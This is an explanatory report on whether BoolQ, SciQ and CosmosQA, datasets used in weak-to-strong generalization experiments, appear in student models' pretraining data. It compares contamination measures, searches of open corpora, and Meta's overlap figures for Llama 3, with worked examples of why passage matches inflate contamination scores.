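# Evidence that standard weak-to-strong datasets appear in student models' pretraining data

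## The datasets, the student models and what counts as exposure

Weak-to-strong generalization is a topic in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers train current language models partly on human judgements of which outputs are good, which works only if humans can tell good outputs from bad ones. A model more capable than its supervisors would learn from labels containing errors that nobody could spot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a way to study this situation before it arises. In this method, a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a much stronger model learns from its faulty labels.

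To score the result, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they mostly use public benchmarks. Before the experiment, the strong model has already been pretrained to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, its pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from the web, where the benchmarks are also available. If the corpus contained a benchmark's questions together with their answers, the strong model might beat its weak teacher just because it had memorized them, and the experiment would then be poor evidence about learning from bad supervision. Researchers call the presence of a dataset's items in training data contamination.

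### The experiment

Burns and colleagues split a dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or premise on the same side. They finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. It then predicts labels for the second half, some of them wrong. The student, a large pretrained model, trains on the second half using only those predicted labels. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels and serves as a ceiling. The researchers then score all three models against the true answers on a test set.

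Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

*Getting started with AI alignment research*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment using OpenAI's published code. GPT-2, the supervisor, scored 65.0%. The larger GPT-2 Medium, the student, scored 69.9% when trained on true labels and 65.5% when trained on GPT-2's labels. The student therefore recovered 0.5 points of the 4.9-point gap, a PGR of about 0.10.

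Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. Their intuition is that weak labels only have to elicit what the student has already learned, not teach it anything new. But a student may have learned to work out the answer to a reading question from the passage, or it may have seen that exact question with its answer during pretraining. Only the first is of much interest for supervising future models, which people would want to use on unsolved problems.

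### Where the questions and the answers come from

The original study, by Burns and colleagues, used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and sentiment, and turned each into a two-way classification task. For instance, a multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one right or wrong answer. The study also used chess puzzles and OpenAI's internal comparisons of ChatGPT replies.

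OpenAI's published code, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), offers just five datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA, a collection of Amazon product reviews, and a public set of preference comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Only the first three are also among the 22. SciQ is the default, so anyone who starts from this code is likely to run at least one of those three.

A separate paper describes how each of the three datasets was built: *BoolQ* (2019) by Clark, Lee and colleagues, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017) by Welbl, Liu and Gardner, and *Cosmos QA* (2019) by Huang, Le Bras and colleagues. The figures for chess and the ChatGPT comparisons come from Burns and colleagues.

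| Dataset | Size | Released | Origin of the text | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | about 16,000 questions (9,400 training, 3,200 development, 3,200 test) | May 2019 | Google searches, paired with Wikipedia passages | one annotator's yes or no |
| SciQ | 13,679 questions (11,679 training, 1,000 validation, 1,000 test) | July 2017 | crowd workers' questions on paragraphs from 28 textbooks | the question writer's own answer |
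| CosmosQA | 35,588 questions (25,588 training, 3,000 development, 7,000 test) | September 2019 | crowd workers' questions on personal blog narratives | the question writer's own answer, with checks by other workers |
| Lichess puzzles | 105,000 in the main experiment (50,000 for the supervisor, 50,000 for the student, 5,000 test) | 2021, in the version used | puzzles from the chess site lichess.org | the first move of the puzzle's solution |
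| ChatGPT comparisons | undisclosed | unreleased | dialogues between a user and an assistant | a human labeler's choice between two replies |

Clark and colleagues built BoolQ from anonymized Google search queries. They kept queries that looked like yes/no questions and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator judged whether each question was clear, looked in the article for a passage that answered it, and marked yes or no. This procedure produced about 13,000 questions. The other 3,000 came from the training set of Natural Questions, an earlier Google dataset, and all of them went into BoolQ's training split. A corpus could therefore contain these 3,000 questions without containing any BoolQ file.

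Only one person labelled each BoolQ question. When three of the dataset's authors answered 110 examples themselves and settled their disagreements, the published labels matched theirs 90% of the time. About half of the mismatches were clear mistakes by the annotator, and the others were debatable. The mistakes could help an investigator, because a model that reproduced them would more plausibly have seen the dataset than reasoned its way to the same wrong answers.

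Welbl and colleagues built SciQ from biology, chemistry, earth science and physics textbooks that were already free to read online, from sources such as CK-12 and OpenStax, which publish under Creative Commons licences. A crowd worker saw three paragraphs, chose one, and wrote a question that the paragraph answered, with an answer of at most three words. A second worker checked the pair and supplied three wrong options, taking up to two from a model's suggestions. A document can therefore cover the same science without coming from SciQ, but one that also contains a question's wording and its three wrong options is almost certainly a copy of the dataset.

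Huang and colleagues built CosmosQA from roughly 21,900 short passages in a 2009 collection of blog posts. When the passages were about ten years old, workers wrote up to two questions on each, mostly about causes, effects, plausible facts or what would have happened otherwise, along with right and wrong answers. Three other workers then checked each question.

In the chess task, the input is the list of moves leading up to the puzzle position, and GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in the same notation. The ChatGPT comparisons are proprietary, so outsiders cannot search for them.

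Release dates rule out some kinds of exposure. A corpus collected before May 2019 cannot contain the roughly 13,000 labelled items that were new in BoolQ, though it may well contain the Wikipedia paragraphs they are based on. It could also contain BoolQ's other 3,000 items, which came from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset. These limits don't apply to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen, the students that matter most here, because developers assembled their corpora after all three question sets were public.

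### The student models

Burns and colleagues used pretrained-only models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Supervisors came from the lower end of this range and students from further up. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in their paper is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. All the models share GPT-4's general architecture and its pretraining dataset, which OpenAI keeps secret.

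Researchers outside OpenAI need models they can download. The released code supports four sizes of GPT-2 and four Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replicated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student and the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. It used the 22 datasets plus a few additions, including a second version of SciQ with the supporting passage restored. EleutherAI set aside four datasets on which all the models were close to perfect, and the student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 datasets.

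Llama 3 and Qwen are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download their parameters but not their pretraining data. Outsiders can search the pretraining data of open-corpus models. Finding BoolQ in one public corpus does not prove that it is in Meta's or Alibaba's, although companies that collect text from the same web probably collect many of the same pages.

### Three levels of exposure

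"The model has seen BoolQ" can mean several things, some of which would help a student model much more than others. In an invented example, a Wikipedia article on the lighthouse at Carrick Head contains the passage "The last keeper left in 1988, when the light became automatic, and the buildings have stood empty since." The BoolQ question is "does anyone live in carrick head lighthouse", and the label is no.

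If the corpus contains the Wikipedia article but nothing else connected with the item, the student has source-text exposure, meaning it was pretrained on the passage but not on the question. For BoolQ the advantage is slight, because the experiment provides the passage anyway. This exposure does not count as contamination, since the corpus contains no item from the dataset.

A corpus gives question exposure when it contains a question without its correct answer. This would happen if the corpus also included a travel forum page where somebody asked the same question and got no reply, or a file of BoolQ questions with the labels removed. The student model may have learned the wording, but these texts contain no answer for it to memorize. A forum page whose only reply is a mistaken "yes" also counts as question exposure.

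Answer exposure requires the question and the correct answer to appear together in the pretraining data. The most obvious source is a copy of BoolQ on a code-hosting site, with the passage, the question and the label "false" in one record. A forum reply saying that the place has been empty since 1988 would also count. A student that retained either could answer "no" without reading the passage, and could keep answering "no" when its weak supervisor's label was "yes".

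How much source-text exposure helps a student depends on the dataset. Welbl and colleagues left the passage out of the multiple-choice version of SciQ because it made the questions trivial, and OpenAI's code likewise shows the model only the question and one candidate answer. A student that has memorized the textbook therefore has the deciding fact, which the input omits. CosmosQA, by contrast, includes the blog passage in the input, and Huang and colleagues found that for more than 83% of the questions, the passage does not state the correct answer. Having seen the blog in pretraining should help very little, so any large benefit from memory would have to come from answer exposure.

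A high score on an item with parts missing is not enough to show answer exposure, because a model may infer the missing part from general knowledge or exploit regularities in how people write wrong answers. Huang and colleagues finetuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on CosmosQA's answer options alone, without the passage or question, and it still chose correctly 40.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing among four options. Removing only the question lowered its accuracy from 67.1% to 64.5%. On BoolQ, Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question did very poorly. Those were 2019 models, though, and a modern one may be able to answer some questions, such as whether France has a prime minister, without the passage.

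### Why exposure of any split matters

In a weak-to-strong experiment, exposure to the training items matters as well as exposure to the test items, which benchmark users tend to worry about. A student that has memorized test answers scores higher than its skill warrants, and so does the ceiling model.

The experiment depends on the student seeing only the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, for the half of the data it trains on. If the true labels were already in its pretraining data, the student could avoid copying the supervisor's errors by recalling those labels, without understanding the task. That would look like the generalization researchers hope to find.

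The half that trains the supervisor is a less obvious concern, because the student never sees it during the experiment. But the design assumes that the student has received no true labels for the task. If its pretraining corpus contains several thousand BoolQ records, each with a passage, a question and a correct label, the student has already been trained on true labels, even if it later remembers no individual record. It would have learned what a BoolQ question looks like and what counts as a "yes".

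OpenAI's code scores BoolQ and CosmosQA on their validation splits, not their official test splits. A search limited to the test splits could therefore find no matches without having checked any of the questions on which a study using this code scored its student.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the weak supervisors had the same pretraining data as the students, so any BoolQ or SciQ item in the corpus was available to both. The effects of this shared exposure would cancel out if both models retained the same amount, but a model with much more capacity probably retains more. The student could therefore have memorized an answer that the supervisor lacks, which would widen the performance gap between them and also help the student close it when trained on the supervisor's labels. Where the supervisor has memorized an item, its label improves too, and the supervision is less weak than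 it appears.

The two models EleutherAI paired do not share a corpus, since Meta and Alibaba trained them separately, but a given item may still be in both corpora, in one or in neither. The choice of pair may also affect how much the student gains. Goel and colleagues found that students gain more on tasks where their predictions differ more from the supervisor's, which they attribute to complementary knowledge. Models with a common corpus might differ less, but this is a guess, because the measure compares models' predictions rather than their training data.

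### What Burns and colleagues said about leakage

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raised this problem under the name "pretraining leakage", but its concern was broader than contamination. Pretraining data contain many examples of people doing the tasks in question, such as asking and answering questions on forums and explaining why an answer is wrong. A future superhuman model would have no comparable record of superhuman performance to learn from, so its best abilities might be latent and harder to draw out with weak labels. If so, today's results are too optimistic even if no benchmark item ever entered the corpus.

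Burns and colleagues gave SciQ as an example. They thought it "highly likely" that the GPT-4 series' pretraining data contained simple science questions similar to SciQ's, at least implicitly. This is a much weaker claim than saying that SciQ itself was there, and "implicitly" does not correspond to any of the three levels of exposure. The claim was also a judgement, as they reported no count of matching documents and no test of whether the models could recall SciQ items. Their judgement still deserves some weight as an informed opinion about what a web-scale collection must contain, because they worked at the company that built the corpus.

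Burns and colleagues also conjectured that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning. In prompting, the researcher describes the task in words, sometimes with a few worked examples, and doesn't change the model's parameters. They found that prompting with five examples became competitive with finetuning for their largest models, and they suspected that prompting works especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in ordinary text. They left testing the conjecture to future work.

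The computer vision experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" comes closest to testing whether the effect depends on students having seen the answers in pretraining. It used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students had seen no classification labels in pretraining, yet they performed well above AlexNet, so the effect can occur without answer exposure. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect on BoolQ or SciQ depends on such exposure.

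Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their development work, which guards against tuning a method to the test answers but not against those answers appearing in the pretraining data. They also replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers, for confidentiality. Readers can see that results vary widely across the 22 datasets but cannot tell which curve is SciQ's or whether it differs from the rest.

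## Searching open corpora for BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA

Researchers cannot search the pretraining data of GPT-4, Llama 3 or Qwen, so they search open corpora. Many of these start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 is a filtered version of the April 2019 crawl, OSCAR and DCLM-baseline draw on other crawls, and FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that look educational. The Pile (2020) and RedPajama (2023) mix web pages with books, code and academic papers.

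One search found no CosmosQA test questions in four of these corpora. Several searches found BoolQ text, but often only the Wikipedia passages without the questions. None of these searches included SciQ.

### How a search matches text

A corpus can run to many terabytes, so researchers build an index and search that instead. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses Elasticsearch, search software that stores a list of the documents containing each word. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index popular in genetics, and fits 46 terabytes of text into an index less than half that size. Both systems can count how often a string occurs, but researchers still have to decide how much of a dataset item must match before they count it as found.

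The strictest rule requires an exact match of every input field. A BoolQ item has two input fields, the passage and the question, and Elazar and colleagues counted the item only if a single document contained both, word for word. The two could be pages apart or in reverse order. They ignored the labels because some test sets have none and the same label may be a word in one copy and a number in another. A match therefore shows that the corpus contains the question, but not whether the document also gives the answer.

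Other measures count partial matches. N-gram overlap, for example, is the share of an item's runs of n consecutive words that occur somewhere in the corpus. OpenAI's researchers used runs of 8 to 13 words for GPT-3. Very short runs can match by chance, and a small edit can stop a long run from matching.

Xu and colleagues count characters instead of words. They take the 50-character substring that starts at each word of an item and calculate a score:

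η = (substrings that occur in the corpus) / (all substrings taken from the item)

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or above. For example, if an item has 25 substrings and 15 of them occur in the corpus, η is 15/25 = 60% and the item is suspicious. The matching substrings can come from different documents, so even a high score does not prove that any one document contains the whole item.

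In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used the longest common substring, the longest unbroken stretch of text that an item shares with the corpus. They divided its length by the item's length, so a value of 1 means the corpus contains the item word for word.

### Passages without their questions

All of the partial measures can mislead on BoolQ, because its passages are so much longer than its questions. Suppose that a corpus contains a 100-word Wikipedia passage but not the 10-word question that goes with it. Of the item's 110 words, 100 are in the corpus, so the item as a whole is about 91% matched. The question alone is 0% matched. If every word has five letters, the measures give these results:

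| Measure | Passage and question together | Question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the matching field | 100 of 110 (91%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Runs of 13 words | 88 of 98 (90%) | no runs to check |
| 50-character substrings | 92 of 102 (90%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Longest common substring | 100 of 110 words (91%) | a few words, by chance |
| Every field in one document | not found | not applicable |

This item is dirty under the 80% cut, even though the corpus contains only its source text. A 10-word question is also too short to contain a 13-word run, so every run that touches the question includes part of the passage. A high figure for BoolQ, such as Meta's for Llama 3, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the matched text included the passage.

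Real corpora can also contain far more of a dataset's passages than its questions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for the test items of QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question. They found 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions.

SQuAD, an older set of questions about Wikipedia passages, raises the same difficulty. For reading-comprehension datasets, Xu and colleagues scored only the passage, not the question. They rated 40.1% of the SQuAD entries they tested as dirty in DCLM-baseline and described the benchmark as heavily contaminated. The score shows only that DCLM-baseline contains many of the Wikipedia paragraphs that SQuAD uses. BoolQ was not in their study, but scoring it the same way would mostly have measured how much of Wikipedia a corpus contained.

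### BoolQ

Elazar and colleagues' rule avoids this error because it does not count a passage that appears without its question. They started from PromptSource, a public collection of prompts for 279 datasets, and kept the 82 datasets that they could download automatically and had a test split and at least two input fields. They then searched C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama for the test items. The table gives the percentage of test items they found for BoolQ, CosmosQA and four other datasets. All except CosmosQA belong to SuperGLUE, a collection of language benchmarks.

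| Dataset | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | 0.00 | 3.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| MultiRC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WiC | 64.43 | 49.43 | 18.57 | 60.21 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| COPA | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 100.00 |

BoolQ has about 3,200 test questions, so 3.05% is roughly 100 questions and 0.03% is one. The matches in OSCAR could come from a copy of the dataset or from websites that combine popular Google searches with extracts from Wikipedia, and the percentages don't distinguish the two. A website that answers the search would expose a student model to the answer, but a copy of the test split probably would not, because SuperGLUE withholds its test labels.

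The zero result for C4 is weak evidence that BoolQ is absent from web corpora, because C4 dates from April 2019, a month before BoolQ's release. About half of the unique documents in RedPajama come from C4, so they also predate BoolQ.

The search found every COPA test item and two-thirds of the RTE test items in RedPajama, so the corpus certainly contains some SuperGLUE data. But those items are short, whereas BoolQ and MultiRC have long passages, in which a single missing accent or footnote marker prevents an exact match. The BoolQ result may mean that RedPajama contains almost none of the test split, or that its copies differ slightly from the originals.

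A high percentage can be misleading too. In WiC, another of the 22 datasets in the original weak-to-strong study, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Many of those sentences are usage examples from dictionaries such as Wiktionary. If a dictionary page lists both examples under the same word, the search counts it as a match, even though the page doesn't come from the dataset.

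Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for BoolQ's test items and found 2.4% of them, while Elazar and colleagues found none. The two results are compatible because Elazar and colleagues required the passage and the question to be in the same document. Dodge and colleagues searched for input text without that requirement, and ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation. They report a single figure for BoolQ, not separate figures for passages and questions. Since C4 is older than BoolQ, the matches cannot come from a copy of the dataset. They must be Wikipedia passages, or questions that other people had also asked online.

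Both of these searches covered BoolQ's test split, but OpenAI's weak-to-strong code scores its student on the validation split. Bordt and colleagues searched for the validation questions before inserting benchmark questions into training text, to find out how many were already there. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 44,000 questions from seven benchmarks, including roughly 2,900 from BoolQ. For each question, they looked for the longest substring it shared with 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of FineWeb-Edu.

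Four of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, overlapped very little with the corpus. The other three, ARC-Easy, MMLU and especially BoolQ, included items with very high overlap. Many of the BoolQ overlaps were in the passages. As the worked example shows, matching the Wikipedia paragraph alone can produce an overlap value of about 0.91, so only a value very close to 1 would indicate that the corpus also contained the question.

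Bordt and colleagues then compared the best match for each question with its ten best matches. On BoolQ, the ten best were clearly shorter overall, so the closely matching text usually occurs fewer than ten times in the corpus. One would expect this if a few websites had copied the same Wikipedia paragraph.

Text that overlaps with a question does not necessarily include the answer either. In an ARC-Easy example from the same paper, FineWeb-Edu contains a question about building an icehouse with all four options, but the quoted text does not mark the correct one. A longest-common-substring score would hardly distinguish this question exposure from a page that also gave the answer.

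### CosmosQA

Elazar and colleagues found none of CosmosQA's roughly 7,000 test questions in any of the four corpora. C4 again predates the dataset, so it could not have contained them. But the lack of matches in the later corpora makes it unlikely that clean copies of the test split were widespread in the web pages those corpora drew on.

The results for CosmosQA's test questions are less informative about the rest of the dataset. CosmosQA's creators kept the test labels private, so only copies of the training and validation splits could expose a student model to the labelled answers, and the search covered neither split. People who upload a dataset often upload all of it, so the absence of the test questions is some evidence that the other splits are absent too. But a tutorial or research paper that quotes a few examples is more likely to take them from the labelled splits.

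The result also does not rule out source-text exposure, because a corpus could contain thousands of the original blog posts without producing a match under this rule. Searching for the passages alone would show whether the corpus contains them, though such exposure should help a student very little on CosmosQA.

### SciQ and the datasets most like it

SciQ is not among the 82 datasets that Elazar and colleagues searched for, the seven in the FineWeb-Edu search or the 24 in the Infini-gram mini study, and Dodge and colleagues do not include it in their results for C4. It would be easy to search for, because its test split is small and finding a question's wrong options would indicate a copy of the dataset. The search would have to leave out the supporting textbook paragraph to avoid the same problem as BoolQ. Xu and colleagues run a public website where anyone can look up a string in the corpora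 they indexed.

Until someone reports such a search, the best available evidence comes from similar datasets. Xu and colleagues tested three others from the original 22. They scored up to 1,000 test items from each, using only the question without the answer options. The table gives the percentage of items they rated dirty.

| Dataset | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
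|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| Social IQa | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenbookQA is probably the best guide to SciQ, because both consist of multiple-choice science questions that crowd workers wrote for the dataset. Unlike many real exam questions, these were not online beforehand. One OpenbookQA question, about what a red-tailed hawk would swoop down on, reached The Pile through a research paper that used it as an example. SciQ is a year older and has had at least as long to spread this way. But OpenbookQA is a more common test of language models, so people probably quote it more often.

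Despite its zeros, HellaSwag had many partial matches. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of the 1,000 HellaSwag items were classed as suspicious, meaning that between 20% and 80% of their substrings appeared in the corpus. HellaSwag takes much of its text from the how-to website WikiHow, so these matches probably come from source text in the corpus.

The results also vary a lot between crawls. OpenbookQA's dirty rate doubled between the January and February crawls, and SQuAD's rose from 2.7% to 33.0%. A company that chooses and filters crawls itself could therefore end up with much more or much less of a dataset than any public corpus contains.

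To find out whether the flagged questions came with their answers, Xu and colleagues took the substring of each dirty item that was rarest in the corpus and retrieved it with 400 characters of text on either side. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the results. Across all 24 benchmarks, these were the percentages of dirty items in each category:

| What the corpus contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
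|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the answer as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Question with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The top two rows show answer exposure, and the third shows question exposure. The unrelated matches came from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unconnected dialogue.

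Reading-comprehension datasets may inflate the top row. SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage, so any page with the passage contains the words of the answer, even without the question. SQuAD and CoQA, another reading-comprehension dataset, account for 493 of the roughly 1,700 dirty items in DCLM-baseline. But even if all 493 were in the top row, about three-quarters of the remaining dirty items would still have appeared with their answers. So if a corpus contains SciQ's questions, it probably contains their answers too.

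### The CONDA database

In 2024, a workshop on data contamination called CONDA began collecting findings of this kind in a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the database's 566 entries as of June 2024, which came from 23 contributors and covered 91 datasets. The report's lists of contaminated test and development sets do not include SciQ, CosmosQA or BoolQ.

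They do list SuperGLUE, which includes BoolQ, as present in C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama. But an entry for the whole collection is weak evidence about BoolQ itself. In The Pile, for example, Elazar and colleagues matched 18.57% of the test items from WiC, another SuperGLUE task, and none from BoolQ.

The lists contain only positive findings, so the absence of SciQ and CosmosQA is not reassuring either. A dataset would be missing if researchers had searched for it without success, as with CosmosQA, or if nobody had searched for it. OpenbookQA is listed, with reports of contamination for GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, among other models. Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are hard to compare because they come from such different methods.

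### What exact matching misses

These searches look for the same words or characters in the same order. Xu and colleagues' search is also case-sensitive. BoolQ's questions are in lower case, so the search would miss "does anyone live in carrick head lighthouse" on a page with the heading "Does anyone live in Carrick Head lighthouse?"

Partial scoring can still detect items with small edits. If the corpus contained the 110-word example above with one word in the middle changed, about 9 of the 102 substrings would fail to match, so the item would still score 91% and count as dirty. A search that required an exact match of all fields would miss it.

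None of these measures can reliably detect a paraphrase. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training texts that pose the same task as a benchmark item in different words, pose a broader task that includes it, or contain the idea needed to solve it. For Olmo 3, an open-corpus model, they searched all of the post-training data (the examples used after pretraining) and a random 1% of the pretraining data.

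Spiesberger and colleagues computed an embedding for every text, which is a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They then picked out the training texts closest to each benchmark item and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. When they checked its judgments against their own labels, the model had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It had missed 16.5% to 30.4% of the pairs in which one task was only part of the other, so their counts are probably too low.

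They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They tried to remove these duplicates with the filters that AI developers use for decontamination. The most effective single filter was the 50-character match that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters combined caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

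Filtering also missed some exact copies. Olmo 3's developers had decontaminated their data, but one of their post-training datasets still contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which they reported results. They have since corrected the error.

Semantic duplicates can raise scores, even on items that have no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MBPP. Its accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on the original problems in that half and by 7 on the other half. Finetuning on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 and 9 points, respectively. This suggests that in weak-to-strong experiments, a student that has seen answers to the supervisor's half of a dataset could also do better on the half used to train or test the student.

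Texts that were only similar in topic had no such effect. The researchers also finetuned Olmo 3 on the training texts whose embeddings were closest to MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. None of these texts were duplicates, and the model's accuracy on MuSR barely changed. A large collection of general science questions is therefore less worrying for SciQ than a small number of reworded SciQ questions. However, these experiments used finetuning, and the same texts scattered through a pretraining corpus might have a different effect.

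MBPP is also an extreme case. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have independently written code to do. SciQ may be similar, because its questions are about standard textbook facts. A quiz page that asks which gas plants absorb, and gives the answer, could duplicate a SciQ question without sharing a long run of words with it. Some BoolQ questions are probably common too, since they began as Google searches. CosmosQA's questions are about incidents in obscure personal blog posts, so anyone who had not seen the dataset would be unlikely to ask them. Finding no exact matches is therefore better evidence that a student's pretraining data lacks CosmosQA's questions than that it lacks SciQ's.

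## What developers report about their own training data

Some developers publish the results of searching their own pretraining corpora, which outsiders cannot search. Meta found that 96% of BoolQ overlapped with Llama 3's pretraining data, but most of this overlap may come from BoolQ's Wikipedia passages rather than its questions. Neither Meta's figures for Llama 3 nor OpenAI's for GPT-3 cover SciQ or CosmosQA.

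Some developers also add labelled datasets to the training data on purpose. These datasets could matter more for weak-to-strong experiments than accidental copies, because they include the correct answers. Developers usually filter such data, but mainly to protect the benchmarks on which they report scores.

### BoolQ in Llama 3's corpus

Meta's analysis is the closest thing to direct evidence about a student model, because EleutherAI used Llama 3 8B as its student. Meta's figures are for Llama 3.1, but EleutherAI may have used a slightly earlier version.

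Meta took each benchmark item and looked for every run of eight consecutive tokens in the pretraining corpus. A token counts as matched if it belongs to at least one run that occurs there. The item's score is the share of its tokens that are matched:

coverage = (tokens in a matching 8-token run) / (all tokens in the item)

An item counts as contaminated if its coverage reaches a threshold. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold at which contamination seemed to raise the models' scores the most, provided the effect was statistically significant. The table shows the results for BoolQ and four other datasets from the original weak-to-strong study.

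| Dataset | Contaminated items (%) | Estimated gain, 8B (points) | Estimated gain, 70B | Estimated gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 96 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| HellaSwag | 85 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Social IQa | 63 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 55 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| OpenbookQA | 21 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Meta scored whole examples, which for BoolQ would normally include the passage. In the earlier example of a 100-word passage with a 10-word question, a corpus that contained only the passage would cover about 91% of the words. Llama 3's corpus could therefore contain nearly all of BoolQ's passages and none of its questions, and most items would still count as contaminated at any threshold below about 90%.

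The percentages also depend heavily on the threshold. Meta lists SQuAD at 0%, although SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia. Meta explains that low thresholds flagged much of SQuAD but revealed no performance gain. The difference between 0% for SQuAD and 96% for BoolQ is therefore partly due to the thresholds Meta chose, and it doesn't show that the corpus contains more of BoolQ.

### How reliable is the four-point gain?

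Meta took its measure of the effect on scores from Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, who call it the estimated performance gain:

estimated gain = (score on all items) − (score on clean items)

For example, a model that scores 80% on all of BoolQ but 76% on the clean questions has an estimated gain of 4 points.

Only 4% of BoolQ's items are clean. Its validation split has 3,270 questions, so if Meta used that split, the clean score is based on about 130 of them. Five more correct answers among those 130 would have removed nearly all of the 8B model's gain.

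To judge whether a gain could be due to chance, Singh and colleagues divide it by its standard error:

z = (estimated gain) / (σ / √N)

Here N is the number of clean questions and σ is the standard deviation of the question scores on the whole benchmark. For a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly, σ is 0.4. With 130 clean questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a gain of 4.0 points gives a z of about 1.1. Researchers usually require a z of around 2 to call a result significant. Meta says it left out benchmarks whose results were not significant, so it may have used more than 130 clean questions or a more lenient test.

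Meta's way of choosing thresholds also tends to inflate the estimates. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the largest gain tends to select a threshold at which the few remaining clean items happen to be hard.

The clean items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. A BoolQ item might count as clean because its passage comes from an obscure article, or because the passage contains tables and unusual symbols that web pages reproduce differently. If questions on such passages are harder, the estimated gain will be positive even if no model has memorized anything.

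The similar gains across model sizes fit this explanation. The estimated gains on BoolQ are almost the same for the 8B and 405B models, although one would expect the larger model to memorize far more. This is only suggestive, since a larger model that already scores well has less room to benefit from remembered answers.

Memorization seems unlikely to explain an odd result in EleutherAI's replication. On OpenbookQA, one of the four datasets that EleutherAI set aside, the supervisor, student and ceiling models all scored above 0.999 on ROC AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Yet Meta flagged only 21% of OpenbookQA and estimated a gain of 3 points for its 8B model, and EleutherAI's supervisor was a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. A formatting error that let the models distinguish right answers from wrong ones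 would be a simpler explanation.

### GPT-3 and its reading passages

OpenAI published a similar analysis in 2020 for GPT-3, a predecessor of the GPT-4 models in the original weak-to-strong study. Before training, its researchers had tried to remove benchmark text from the corpus. Wherever they found a 13-word run from a benchmark's test or development set, they cut the run and a 200-character window around it. They ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents; most of these runs were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

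A bug in the filter left some of the overlap in place, particularly in long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Even without the bug, the filter would not have covered the benchmarks' training splits, which supply most of the items in a weak-to-strong experiment.

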